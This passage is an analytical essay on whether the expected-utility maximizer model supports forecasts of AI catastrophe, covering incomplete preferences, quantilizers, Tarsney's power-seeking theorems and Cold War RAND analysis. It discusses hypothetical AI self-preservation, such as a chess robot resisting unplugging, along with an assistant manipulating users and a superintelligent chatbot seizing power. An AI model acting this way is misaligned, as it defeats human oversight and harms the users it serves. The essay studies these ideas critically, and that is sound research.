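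One omission that does concern the machine is the amount of computation that rational choice can require. Suppose an agent prefers road networks that allow a short tour of every town. With 20 towns there are about 60 million billion possible tours, and no one knows a method that stays quick for every network as the number of towns grows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by the economist Modibo Camara, who showed that for a large class of utility functions, an agent can't tractably obey the axioms of rationality and also maximize its utility function. It can either maximize approximately and violate the axioms, or obey the axioms and give up on getting even close to the best result by its original utility function. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to remove its inconsistencies because they waste resources, but removing them sometimes wastes more.

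The obvious reply is that approximate maximizers may be dangerous enough. A formula that AI researchers use to model imperfect human choices, called Boltzmann rationality, shows why:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

Here P(c) is the probability of making choice c, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best. The chess robot from earlier expected 995 wins if it prevented its owner from unplugging it and 900 if it did nothing. If those are its only options, it resists 72 per cent of the time when β is 0.01 and 99 per cent of the time when β is 0.05. Comparing 995 with 900 is easy even if finding the perfect plan is intractable.

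This reply assumes that the agent's errors are random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the formula as an account of people because human errors are systematic, and the same objection applies to machines. A robot that saves effort by searching only over chess moves never considers the plug, so it never compares 995 with 900. The danger can arise with limited computation, but only if the machine's shortcuts leave resistance among the options it considers.

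The optimizer model also leaves out training. The formula for expected utility includes a utility function but doesn't explain where it came from. In much of machine learning, developers adjust a system according to a numerical reward, but this doesn't show that the reward is the system's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that AI researchers use the word "reward" loosely, sometimes for the desirability of a state, sometimes for a signal that promotes learning and sometimes for a goal. Someone who confuses these meanings will think that training has determined the system's goal, when it may have determined only how the system behaved in training.

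Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest studying the training process directly, but this doesn't clearly favor either side. Some of the work they cite describes how training could lead to power-seeking or deception, while another piece gives reasons to think deception unlikely. They also suggest asking what kinds of AI would be competitive. Eric Drexler's economic analysis points toward AI services instead of independent agents. Dan Hendrycks uses evolutionary reasoning to ask whether increasingly capable systems would displace human control, a question that arises whether or not the systems are maximizers. A critic who considers training and competition may therefore reject the optimizer model and still find a path to catastrophe.

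The paper focuses on the optimizer model's omission of norms and roles. People don't pursue one goal in every part of their lives. The same woman has different aims and duties as a parent and as an employee. The paper argues that AI systems should work similarly, each following standards for its role that the people with a stake in it have agreed on. A program that proves theorems or plans a route does a limited amount of computing on a limited task, and it can't prefer to keep running because it has no representation of its own existence. In 2024 the paper could describe most AI systems as tools in this sense, but it already raised concerns about general-purpose assistants, which work across many tasks and might know enough about the world to represent themselves and their users.

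Giving an AI assistant a different reward function for each instruction can give it a reason to manipulate users. Suppose it scores 9 when it carries out an easy request and 4 when it carries out a hard one. If its utility is the sum of its scores, it gains 5 every time it talks a user out of a hard request and into an easy one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. It arises because the assistant still maximizes its total score across all instructions. To remove the incentive, they turn to a kind of agent that the coherence theorems seemed to rule out.

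### Whole histories

Omohundro and many later writers used coherence theorems to argue that any sufficiently advanced agent would act like a maximizer. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, several writers, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, have objected that this conclusion is nearly empty even if the theorems are sound.

Any agent can be described as maximizing expected utility. The utility function can be defined over histories, which are complete records of everything the agent observes and does. It gives a history the value 1 if every action in it is the one this agent would take at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent is then certain to get 1, the highest possible score, by behaving as it does. This is true even of an agent that does nothing. It is also true of Omohundro's driver, who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago. He is inconsistent and wastes gas if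 his preferences are about which city to be in, but if they are about whole journeys, he may prefer to drive in circles, in which case he has wasted nothing.

Even a rock acts as if it maximized some utility function, so no one can predict from this description alone that a machine will resist being unplugged. That prediction also requires an assumption about what the machine's utility function is like.

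Defenders of the optimizer model can limit the range of utility functions it covers. Bostrom's argument was about goals such as calculating the decimals of pi, which concern results in the world and are easier to achieve with more resources. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that stronger conclusions follow once a theorist sets such a limit. They cite proofs that maximizers with a wide range of goals seek power or avoid being shut down, as long as they know that a shutdown button exists. Companies also have a reason to build systems that get results, since few customers will pay for systems that don't.

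Defenders can add that some utility functions are better explanations than others. The driver's is as long as a full list of his actions, and only someone who already knows what he would do can write it down. "It tries to win at chess" is short, and it lets a weak player predict who will win. The claim that a machine maximizes some simple function of the state of the world could easily be false, which makes it worth testing.

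Both replies are good, but both give up using the theorem to make predictions. They leave only the claim that people will build, or training will produce, machines with goals of a certain kind. That claim about engineering may well be true, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not prove it.

### Options an agent can't rank

The other objection is to the theorems' axioms, particularly completeness, which rules out options that an agent can't rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 for staying would settle the matter, but it doesn't. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

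The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has argued that such gaps leave an agent open to exploitation. Let A be staying, A-minus staying with $100 less, and B moving. She prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either. A trader offers her B in exchange for A, then A-minus in exchange for B, and nothing in her preferences rules out either trade. If she accepts both, she is back where she started with $100 less. This can't happen to someone whose preferences are complete and transitive. If she were indifferent between A and B, and between B and A-minus, she would also have to be indifferent between A and A-minus, but she prefers A.

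Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Elliott Thornley found a way for the agent to avoid being exploited this way. She can refuse any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She may still swap A for B, but she then refuses the trader's offer of A-minus because it is worse than A, which she gave up earlier. She ends with B, which is not worse than what she began with, and her preferences are still incomplete. Sami Petersen has developed the idea into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from such exploitation. If that is right, an agent can avoid sure losses without being a maximizer.

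Gustafsson replies that under Thornley's rule, two agents can both hold B, have the same preferences and face the same offer of A-minus, yet only one may take it, because the other once gave up A. He holds that a rational choice should depend only on what lies ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the argument counts against his principle instead, and ordinary life seems to support their view, since people often remember what they passed up and take care not to end up with less. A defender might add that although the rule is only as reliable as the agent's memory, the same is true of most plans.

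Another reply is that the agent starts to look like a maximizer anyway. When she refuses to give up B for A-minus, she acts as though she ranked B higher, and a maximizer could have made the same series of trades. But she won't give anything up to move between options she can't rank, and for AI risk that matters more than how she looks. Suppose the chess robot prefers more wins to fewer when it compares histories in which its owner unplugs it at the same moment, or never does, and can't rank any other pair. If it resists, it loses five wins in the histories where it would have kept running anyway, and gets only a change in the odds between histories it can't rank. The calculation that moved it from 900 to 995 no longer applies, because that calculation averaged over those unranked histories. The robot has lost its reason to interfere with the plug, though it would need a further rule about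 uncertain options to guarantee that it won't.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, propose the same repair for their assistant. The assistant would rank better and worse ways of carrying out a hard request, but it would not compare histories in which the user makes a hard request with histories in which the user makes an easy one. It would therefore gain nothing by changing the user's mind.

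The best defense of the optimizer model is that agents with incomplete preferences may be possible without being likely. Developers usually train systems on a single score, which ranks every outcome, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale. Critics also can't assume that a company would leave gaps in a system's preferences if it could make more money by closing them. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite economics research in which competitive markets protect agents who depart from expected utility, and other research in which such preferences are stable under evolution. Omohundro therefore can't assume that competition would eliminate these preferences.

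### The four conditions applied

The optimizer model inherited a Cold War error only if the same omission misled Cold War analysts and now makes advanced AI look catastrophic. Limited computation is the omission with the strongest Cold War evidence, since it explains why Alchian and Williams cooperated when game theory predicted they wouldn't. But Nash understood the problem at the time, and failing to predict how two colleagues would play a game doesn't show that analysts gave generals bad advice. Most forms of the AI argument also survive once limited computation is taken into account, because a machine that can't find the best plan may still recognize that being unplugged would interfere with its goals.

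The danger does depend on the model's omission of incomplete preferences and limited roles, because including them removes the robot's reason to resist and the assistant's reason to manipulate. But the evidence for a Cold War parallel is weak. The closest counterpart is the planner who must choose between deterring a war and winning it, and Kahn and Mann showed their audience that choice instead of averaging the two goals together. Alchian and Kessel's warning about aircraft comes closer to alleging real harm, but it concerned the environment in which people used the studies. Training has no clear counterpart, since nobody at RAND had to ask how a general had acquired his goals.

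It is harder to settle whether people who use the optimizer model correct for its omissions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the dominant practice in AI alignment "has yet to absorb the thrust of these debates". Even if the omissions are deliberate, as defenders say, analysts can still forget to correct for them. The model in the bomber example was good enough for deciding what to buy but misleading about when to choose targets. Similarly, the optimizer model may be a sound guide to what a maximizer would do about its off-switch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept it as one, since they count the risks of capable maximizers among their reasons for building something else. But the model is no guide to whether companies will build maximizers, which requires evidence about real systems, including how coherent the preferences of language models have turned out to be.

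## The maximizer as limiting case, idealization or prediction

Critics of the optimizer model point out that no real machine is a perfect maximizer. Defenders usually reply that they never thought one was, because the maximizer is an idealization. Scientists constantly rely on false assumptions, which do no harm if they suit the purpose. But writers on AI risk have used the maximizer for several purposes, and some leave them more open to criticism than others.

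### Five uses for a false model

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg defines idealization as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. He observes that thirty years of work had produced little agreement about what idealization is or what justifies it. In Galilean idealization, one of his three kinds, a scientist simplifies a problem to make it manageable and expects to restore the missing factors later. A physicist who ignores air resistance when calculating the swing of a pendulum can add a term for it when she needs a more accurate answer. In minimalist idealization, the scientist keeps only the factors that matter most to an effect and has no plan to restore the rest. The nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, for example, moved coins around a board to show how mild preferences about neighbors could produce a segregated city.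 Adding streets and house prices would have made his model more realistic without making the mechanism any clearer. The third kind, which matters less for the maximizer, is the use of several incompatible models of the same thing.

A limiting case describes what real systems approach as some quantity grows or shrinks. For the maximizer, that quantity is optimizing ability. Rueger (2014), in *Idealized and perspectival representations*, points out that physicists take the same mathematical step, letting a parameter go to zero, for different purposes. He argues that each purpose calls for a different interpretation of the result. So a reader can't tell from the equations what a model is for, and has to look at what its user claims.

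The maximizer can also be a standard of rational choice, as it is for most philosophers. Someone who falls short of the standard has made a mistake, and that mistake doesn't count against the standard.

In his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", the economist Milton Friedman defended using the maximizer purely to predict behavior. In a passage reproduced on the economics website Evonomics, he argued that an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he could measure the angles and do rapid calculations. The player doesn't do this, but he wouldn't be an expert unless he could reach essentially the same result. Friedman also suggested that leaves grow on a tree as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. Leaves don't try to do anything, but this assumption correctly predicts more leaves on the south side.

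Friedman required a hypothesis to specify when it works, though people sometimes remember him as excusing any assumption at all. According to the formula for a body falling in a vacuum, a fall of 64 feet takes about two seconds. A compact ball dropped from a roof takes about that long, and a feather takes much longer. The formula also fails for a ball dropped from an airplane at 30,000 feet, which reaches its top speed well before it lands. Asking whether normal air pressure, 15 pounds per square inch, is close to zero would not show which of these cases the formula fits. Friedman concluded that specifying when the formula works is "an essential part of the hypothesis".

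The political theorist Jon Elster objected, according to a summary in the online reference work Encyclopedia.pub, that people who explain behavior in this way don't identify a mechanism that would produce, without calculation, what a perfect calculator would have chosen. Very precise predictions might make up for the missing mechanism, as he thought they did in quantum mechanics, but theories of rational choice don't make such predictions. The mechanism for billiard players is presumably years of practice, and the candidates for AI are training, competition and the self-improvement Omohundro describes.

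Each use of the maximizer requires its user to show something different.

| Use of the maximizer | What its user has to show |
|---|---|
| Simplification to correct later | The conclusion survives the corrections |
| Minimal model of one mechanism | The mechanism operates in real systems and other factors don't swamp it |
| Limiting case | Real systems move toward the limit and behave similarly before they reach it |
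| Normative standard | Rational agents ought to choose this way |
| As-if predictor | Real systems behave as predicted in stated circumstances |

A writer can correctly claim that an ideally rational agent would resist being unplugged without predicting anything about the systems companies will build.

### What the authors said they were doing

Yudkowsky has defended the use of unrealistic agents at length. He calls the method unbounded analysis, which means working out how a program would behave with more computing power than any physical computer could supply. His main example is chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon, in the first paper on computer chess, described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. The rules limit how long a game can last, so the search is finite, though far too large to carry out. It took another 47 years and several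 new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Shannon had still made progress. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could ever play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from the ones before. He was right that the supposed chess automaton he was writing about had a man hidden inside. But he hadn't thought of searching through possible moves, so he believed he had proved that machine chess was impossible when it was only difficult.

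Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem is. In one sense this has to be true, since a program that works on a small computer would also work on an enormous one. But it doesn't follow that people must find the unbounded solution first. Developers trained language models to hold conversations without first specifying a perfect conversation.

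The best-known unbounded agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes and gives shorter programs more weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it. Yudkowsky values AIXI because Hutter specified it completely, so a critic could explain exactly why the design would wipe out humanity, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else.

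He also warns that results may not carry over to realistic systems, and that some errors will go unnoticed because nobody can run the program. Theorists may simplify away the thing that confused them, and one warning sign is a paper that is "too easy to write". AIXI itself is separate from its environment, connected to it only by what it observes and does, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has an unbounded solution once the agent can drop an anvil on its own head. An agent that can't represent damage to its own hardware is a poor model of self-preservation, which the argument for AI risk relies on heavily.

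Yudkowsky describes unbounded analysis as a simplification that researchers expect to correct. Omohundro instead used the maximizer as a limiting case. His forecast about systems "of any design" depends on his claim that self-improvement would move real systems toward that limit. Yudkowsky has made a similar argument, that optimization penalizes and eventually eliminates agents who accept sure losses. This argument turns a standard for what a rational agent should avoid into a prediction of what a highly optimized agent will do. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) assumes that AI agents maximize expected utility, but he is skeptical of this argument for the assumption.

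Bostrom's machine that makes 32 paperclips and goes on counting them is closest to a minimal model. It isolates one mechanism, an agent's incentive to keep using resources when it loses nothing by doing so, and it is no objection that nobody wants to build such a machine. Bostrom moves toward a forecast when he writes that convergent aims are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". This claim is about a class of possible agents, and it is true only if enough of them resemble the model in the ways that matter.

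The subject can change quickly from a model to real machines. *New paper* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives the abstract of a paper by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor begins by saying that maximizers are "commonly used as a model for idealized agents". She then imagines one that makes money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. By the third sentence she is discussing what happens once AI systems become "sufficiently intelligent". None of this is wrong, but a reader could easily miss the change.

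In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He said explicitly that he was forecasting what people were on course to achieve with the techniques they had, not discussing perfect or provable safety or what is impossible in principle. He told readers that they should already know about orthogonality and instrumental convergence and "why they're true", so he treated the idealized argument as a settled premise of the forecast.

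Much of the list doesn't depend on the optimizer model. For example, Yudkowsky denies that training a system on an exact reward gives it that reward as its goal. Natural selection favored people who reproduced, but people still invented contraception. On this point he agrees with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The model matters most in his remarks about shutdown. He calls a willingness to accept correction "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning" and reports that researchers at MIRI failed to find a working formula for an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't try to cause it. That result concerned idealized agents. To apply it to real ones, he compares training a capable system to accept correction with training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The training might work on the examples it covers, but he expects it to fail on new problems.

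The comparison with arithmetic is persuasive only if resisting shutdown is part of general intelligence in the way that correct sums are part of arithmetic. Yudkowsky thinks that general intelligence does have a simple core of this kind, but MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down is weak evidence for it, since other people might succeed. Thornley's work on incomplete preferences suggests how they might. An agent that can't rank a history in which its owner unplugs it against one in which he doesn't has not made an error comparable to saying that 222 + 222 = 555.

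Yudkowsky and Soares state their forecast in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also tell stories about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest, Mink becomes superintelligent, cages people and makes them chat with it and express constant delight. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a toy example, then add complications. Mink might prefer artificial conversation partners, or strange inputs that trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation does. It might also acquire a taste nobody could have guessed, much as peacocks acquired their tails.

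This is a legitimate way to use a simplification, because it restores some of what the toy example left out and checks whether the conclusion still holds. But the complications all concern what Mink wants. In every version, Mink pursues what it wants with superhuman ability, unrestrained by any role, habit or competing concern. Critics such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this part of the model at least as much as its account of goals, and it stays the same in all the stories.

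### How close to the limit is close enough

Even a sound result about maximizers may not apply to systems that fall short of the limit. For it to apply, real systems must differ from the limiting case mainly in the quantity that the modeler took to an extreme. Their behavior must also change gradually as that quantity grows, and we must know roughly how close they are to the limit. Friedman's feather fails the last condition because air resistance affects it too much for the vacuum formula to be useful.

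A limiting case can be informative about one feature of a real system and misleading about another, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows. Constant defection is the only strict equilibrium of the 100-round game that Alchian and Williams played, and it would still be the only one with a million rounds. If the game never ends, cooperating until the other player defects can also be an equilibrium, provided both players care enough about later rounds. The strict equilibrium therefore doesn't shift gradually toward cooperation as the game gets longer. But by Nash's looser standard, which accepts strategies that come very close to being an equilibrium, the endless game is a good guide to a long one.

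Philosophers disagree about how much a model must be corrected before anyone may rely on it. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) think that the usual account of de-idealization, in which the scientist reverses every distortion, is itself too idealized. They use examples from physics to argue that looser connections to something more realistic can also justify a model. If so, a defender of the optimizer model doesn't have to produce a realistic theory of future AI, and a model that is unrealistic in fewer ways might be enough.

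Taylor's paper introduced such a model, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as imitating people. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as one that ranks these actions by expected utility and returns a random one from the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 1, it behaves like the people it imitates. If q is 0.01, it picks at random from the best 1 per cent of what they might do. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, choosing the best action the base distribution allows.

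The quantilizer's advantage is a guarantee about harms that its designers forgot to include in the utility function. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q can raise the probability of a remaining action by a factor of at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If C(a) is the hidden cost of each action and is never negative, then multiplying by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

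Σ Q(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × C(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most the ordinary expected cost divided by q. Suppose ordinary actions cause a disaster once in a million times. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 times. With q = 0.0001, the bound is one in 100. When q is one in a million or smaller, the bound is 1 or more and gives no protection.

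The bound covers the case that worries Bostrom, in which the disastrous actions are also the ones that score highest. If disastrous actions score badly, the quantilizer avoids them more reliably than people do. The bound depends on the base distribution, and *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust one based on human behavior. A teacher may forget to penalize some possible failures but should remember the mistakes they often make, so the harms missing from the utility function should be ones that people rarely cause.

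Quantilizers partly support both sides of the dispute. The maximum possible danger rises as q falls, which is consistent with the optimizer model. But a quantilizer can choose from the best 1 per cent of actions (q = 0.01) and still be quite safe, so the fact that a perfect maximizer would be catastrophic doesn't show that every useful degree of optimization would be. Working out where the danger becomes unacceptable requires the value of q and the ordinary rate of disaster, neither of which is in the optimizer model.

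The guarantee also fails if the quantilizer makes a series of separate choices. Suppose a crash happens only if a trader makes a certain odd trade three days in a row, and an ordinary trader has a one in 100 chance of making it each day, independently of the other days. An ordinary trader then has a one in a million chance of causing a crash over three days. If the odd trade scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses separately each day will make it every day and cause the crash. If it chose a single plan for all three days, the chance of a crash would be at most one in 10,000.

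A more serious problem is that some tasks may need more optimization than the guarantee allows. If people would stumble on a successful plan only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to succeed reliably, and at that level the guarantee is useless. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky similarly argues that somebody must use AI for a task powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system, and that no weak, safe system could do it. He remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later. If he is right about the task, a safe quantilizer is too weak to help, but if the most valuable uses of AI need only the best 1 per cent of what skilled people already do, the perfect maximizer is a poor guide to them.

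### Power and unknown goals

Tarsney asks how much anyone can predict about a maximizer without knowing its goals. Earlier theorems about power-seeking made fairly specific assumptions, such as that the agent maximizes a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Tarsney assumes only that the agent maximizes expected utility and faces a finite series of choices and chance events ending in one of at least three outcomes. He calls maximization "undeniably a substantive assumption".

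To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. The draw favors no outcome over another and rules out no range of utility functions. The agent almost certainly values some outcomes more than others, since otherwise it would have no goals. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes.

Suppose one position allows an agent to bring about every lottery that another position does, and some more. Tarsney proves that a randomly drawn agent is then more likely to choose the position with more options, though it may be indifferent between the two. If the position with more options extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery,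 and a surviving agent could bring about much the same lottery by doing nothing.

This supports Bostrom and Omohundro, but Tarsney admits that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. He therefore looks for a broader measure that compares how much an agent can bring about, regardless of which outcomes those are. A random agent is still more likely to choose the larger range if it contains a relabeled copy of the smaller one with room to spare on every side.

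He also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of positions. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any outcome it likes, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the rest at about 8 per cent each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 0.25 rather than 0.11. Instrumental convergence therefore can't predict which position a random agent will probably choose unless we know whether agents of its kind are easy or hard to please.

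The result changes when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for a maximizer, whatever its goals. Absolute power is an idealization and probably unattainable, but the appeal of a position changes continuously with the lotteries it offers, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most maximizers would be tempted by it unless they already had excellent prospects or the attempt required giving up a great deal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may reveal fairly little about what AI systems will do in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power.

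This is a good example of how to use a limiting case, since Tarsney shows that the result still roughly holds near the limit. But he varies only the options and keeps the agent a perfect maximizer. Whether the result also holds for imperfect agents depends on the kind of imperfection. An agent that makes random errors, like those in the Boltzmann formula, would usually still take absolute power if offered it, but a quantilizer might not. If people in its position would try to seize power once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would try at most once in 10,000, however attractive the prize.

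Tarsney uses random goals to represent what an observer doesn't know, and he doesn't argue that training produces goals that are anything like random. Real systems might predictably have values that make them avoid power, or values good enough that their power would do no harm. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings. Each is so meek that they would go along if another suggested something else, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza.

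### The case for "only an idealization"

Defenders can make a strong case that these distinctions don't help the critics much. Listing the ways real AI differs from a maximizer only shows that the maximizer is an idealization. To object to the argument, critics have to name a difference that would remove the danger, and many don't. The mechanism requires a system that prefers some outcomes to others and can recognize that it will do worse if somebody switches it off. Random errors leave this mechanism mostly intact. Quantilizers can become more dangerous as they become more effective, and companies have strong reasons to want effective systems. Luo and Chua's looser standard would also allow defenders to rely on partial corrections such as these. And if the possible harm is human extinction, the model doesn't have to be accurate in most cases to justify concern. Tarsney remarks that a 50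 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about".

Calling the maximizer an idealization is a good answer to anyone who complains only that the model is unrealistic. It is a much weaker defense of the forecast, which depends on claims about real machines. A defender has to believe that companies will build systems that can rank being unplugged against continuing to run, that search widely enough to consider interfering with the plug, and that optimize too hard for a guarantee like the quantilizer's to be useful. A critic can dispute any of these claims without misunderstanding how models work, and replying that the maximizer is only an idealization doesn't defend the forecast against that objection.

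The appeal to high stakes has the same limitation. A small probability of extinction would justify a great deal of caution, but that probability doesn't follow from any theorem about maximizers. It depends on how likely real systems are to resemble the model closely enough, which people can estimate only from observations that would differ depending on whether the systems do. Tarsney, who proved that nearly absolute power would tempt most maximizers, says he is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, because it isn't yet clear how hard it will be to train AI systems not to seek power.

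## Worst-case reasoning at RAND and in AI safety

Assuming the worst can seem prudent when the possible harm is human extinction, as it did to many Cold War planners considering a Soviet nuclear attack. Whether the planners were right depends on what they used the assumption for. An engineer who checks that a bridge would stand under the heaviest possible load is using a worst case as a design standard, not predicting traffic. A surgeon who takes the most serious injuries because she can make the most difference there is using bad cases to choose where to work. Someone who says the bridge will fall is making a forecast, which would be wrong if the bridge stood for a century, though the engineer would still have been right to check.

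### Wohlstetter's bombers

In the early 1950s the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter led a study of where the Air Force should base its bombers. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman et al., 1954) compared bases by their distance from Soviet targets, from gaps in Soviet defenses, from their own supplies and from the places where a Soviet attack could start. A base close to the targets shortens the flight but is easier for the enemy to attack, so the study counted the planes the Air Force would lose on the ground as well as in the air. A later RAND summary calls the vulnerability of overseas bases "the most critical soft spot" of the time. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that the defenses planned for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a missile that arrived with almost no warning. Wohlstetter and Hoffman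 thought the Soviet Union might have such a missile by the end of the decade, and it tested one successfully in August 1957.

These were findings about design, since a bomber that an enemy could destroy on the ground is vulnerable whether or not any enemy plans to attack it. But how much to spend on protecting it depends on how likely an attack is, and Wohlstetter knew that a worst case can't settle this. In his lecture outline *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), he asked how an analyst should even define the "worst" contingency, since bombing, bad weather or the defection of an ally could each put a base out of use. He thought minimax methods, which like maximin look only at the worst outcome, could handle some disasters. For others, he thought the analyst had to judge roughly which were more probable and design a force flexible enough to cope.

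His example of a hedge was the B-36 bomber. The Air Force conceived it in April 1941 as insurance against the loss of Britain, then kept it as insurance against failure in the Pacific and trouble with the B-29. Britain held out, the Pacific campaign succeeded, the B-29 turned out well, and the B-36 played no part in the war. The hedge still wasn't a mistake, because the decision to make it didn't depend on believing that Britain would fall.

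Wohlstetter's outline also distinguishes unbiased comparisons from a fortiori ones. In an a fortiori comparison, the analyst tilts the doubtful assumptions against the option she favors. If it still wins, it would win by more under neutral assumptions. Suppose a fixed budget buys 100 bombers at exposed bases or 80 at protected ones, and the analyst favors protection. Her best guess is that an attack would destroy 60 per cent of the exposed bombers or 10 per cent of the protected ones, so 40 exposed bombers or 72 protected ones would survive. For the a fortiori comparison, she instead assumes a weaker attack and poorer shelters, with losses of 35 and 15 per cent. Protection still leaves more bombers, 68 compared with 65.

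Which way an analyst should bias the assumptions depends on the conclusion. Assuming a huge Soviet missile force strengthens the case that American bombers could survive an attack, but it weakens the case of an analyst who wants Congress to pay for more missiles, because it makes his own option look better. Similarly, imagining a brilliant and hostile machine is a demanding test of the claim that a safeguard will hold, but someone who says that AI will probably kill everyone is using the same assumption in place of some of the evidence that claim needs.

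### Two gaps that weren't there

From 1955 to 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would build as many as 700 or 800 long-range heavy bombers, Raymond Garthoff reports in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 converted to tankers. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) blames the overestimate on mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an adversary will do what one would do oneself. Photographs from U-2 spy planes helped the CIA deflate the "bomber gap" by 1958.

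By then a "missile gap" had taken its place. Until March 1957 the agencies had expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviets then successfully tested a missile in August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In December the agencies predicted that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by the middle of 1959 and as many as 500 by the middle of 1961.

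They kept lowering their estimates and kept disagreeing. The table gives their figures for operational ICBM launchers. The figures come from the August 1960 estimate, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*; the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961); the CIA's June estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961); and the September reassessment, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

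| Date of estimate | Year estimated | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | a few |
| September 1961 | 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | no dissent |
| 1960 | 1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 1963 | 150–300 | about 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | no dissent |

The September forecast for 1963 was good. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) reports that in October 1963 the agencies estimated the operational force at 105 to 120 launchers, not counting about 15 at the test range.

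The declassified estimates don't support the more dramatic version that Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, tells in his memoir. He says the 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The American Prospect (1994) also reported that an estimate from later that year showed only four. The majority's figure was 50 to 100 in June and 10 to 25 in September. Even in September, the analysts had not confirmed any launchers at Plesetsk. They thought there might be as few as two, though "four or more" was possible.

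The true number does seem to have been four. The October 1963 estimate says that deployment of the first Soviet ICBM was "limited to four launchers at one complex", and Garthoff also gives four as the actual figure for 1961. So Ellsberg was right about the missiles but apparently wrong about what the analysts knew at the time. He also told The Real News Network that the CIA's official estimate in 1961 was about 120 and the State Department's about 160, while the June text gives 50 to 100 and 75 to 125. Some passages of the September estimate are still secret, but its conclusions can be read. The analysts cut their figure sharply and still allowed for several missiles they might have missed.

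### Why the estimates were too high

Poor intelligence made the error possible. In August 1960 the agencies could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range. Without direct evidence, they relied partly on what they knew of Soviet strategic ideas and on their "sense of the tempo" of the program. The figures fell as better evidence came in, especially from satellite photographs.

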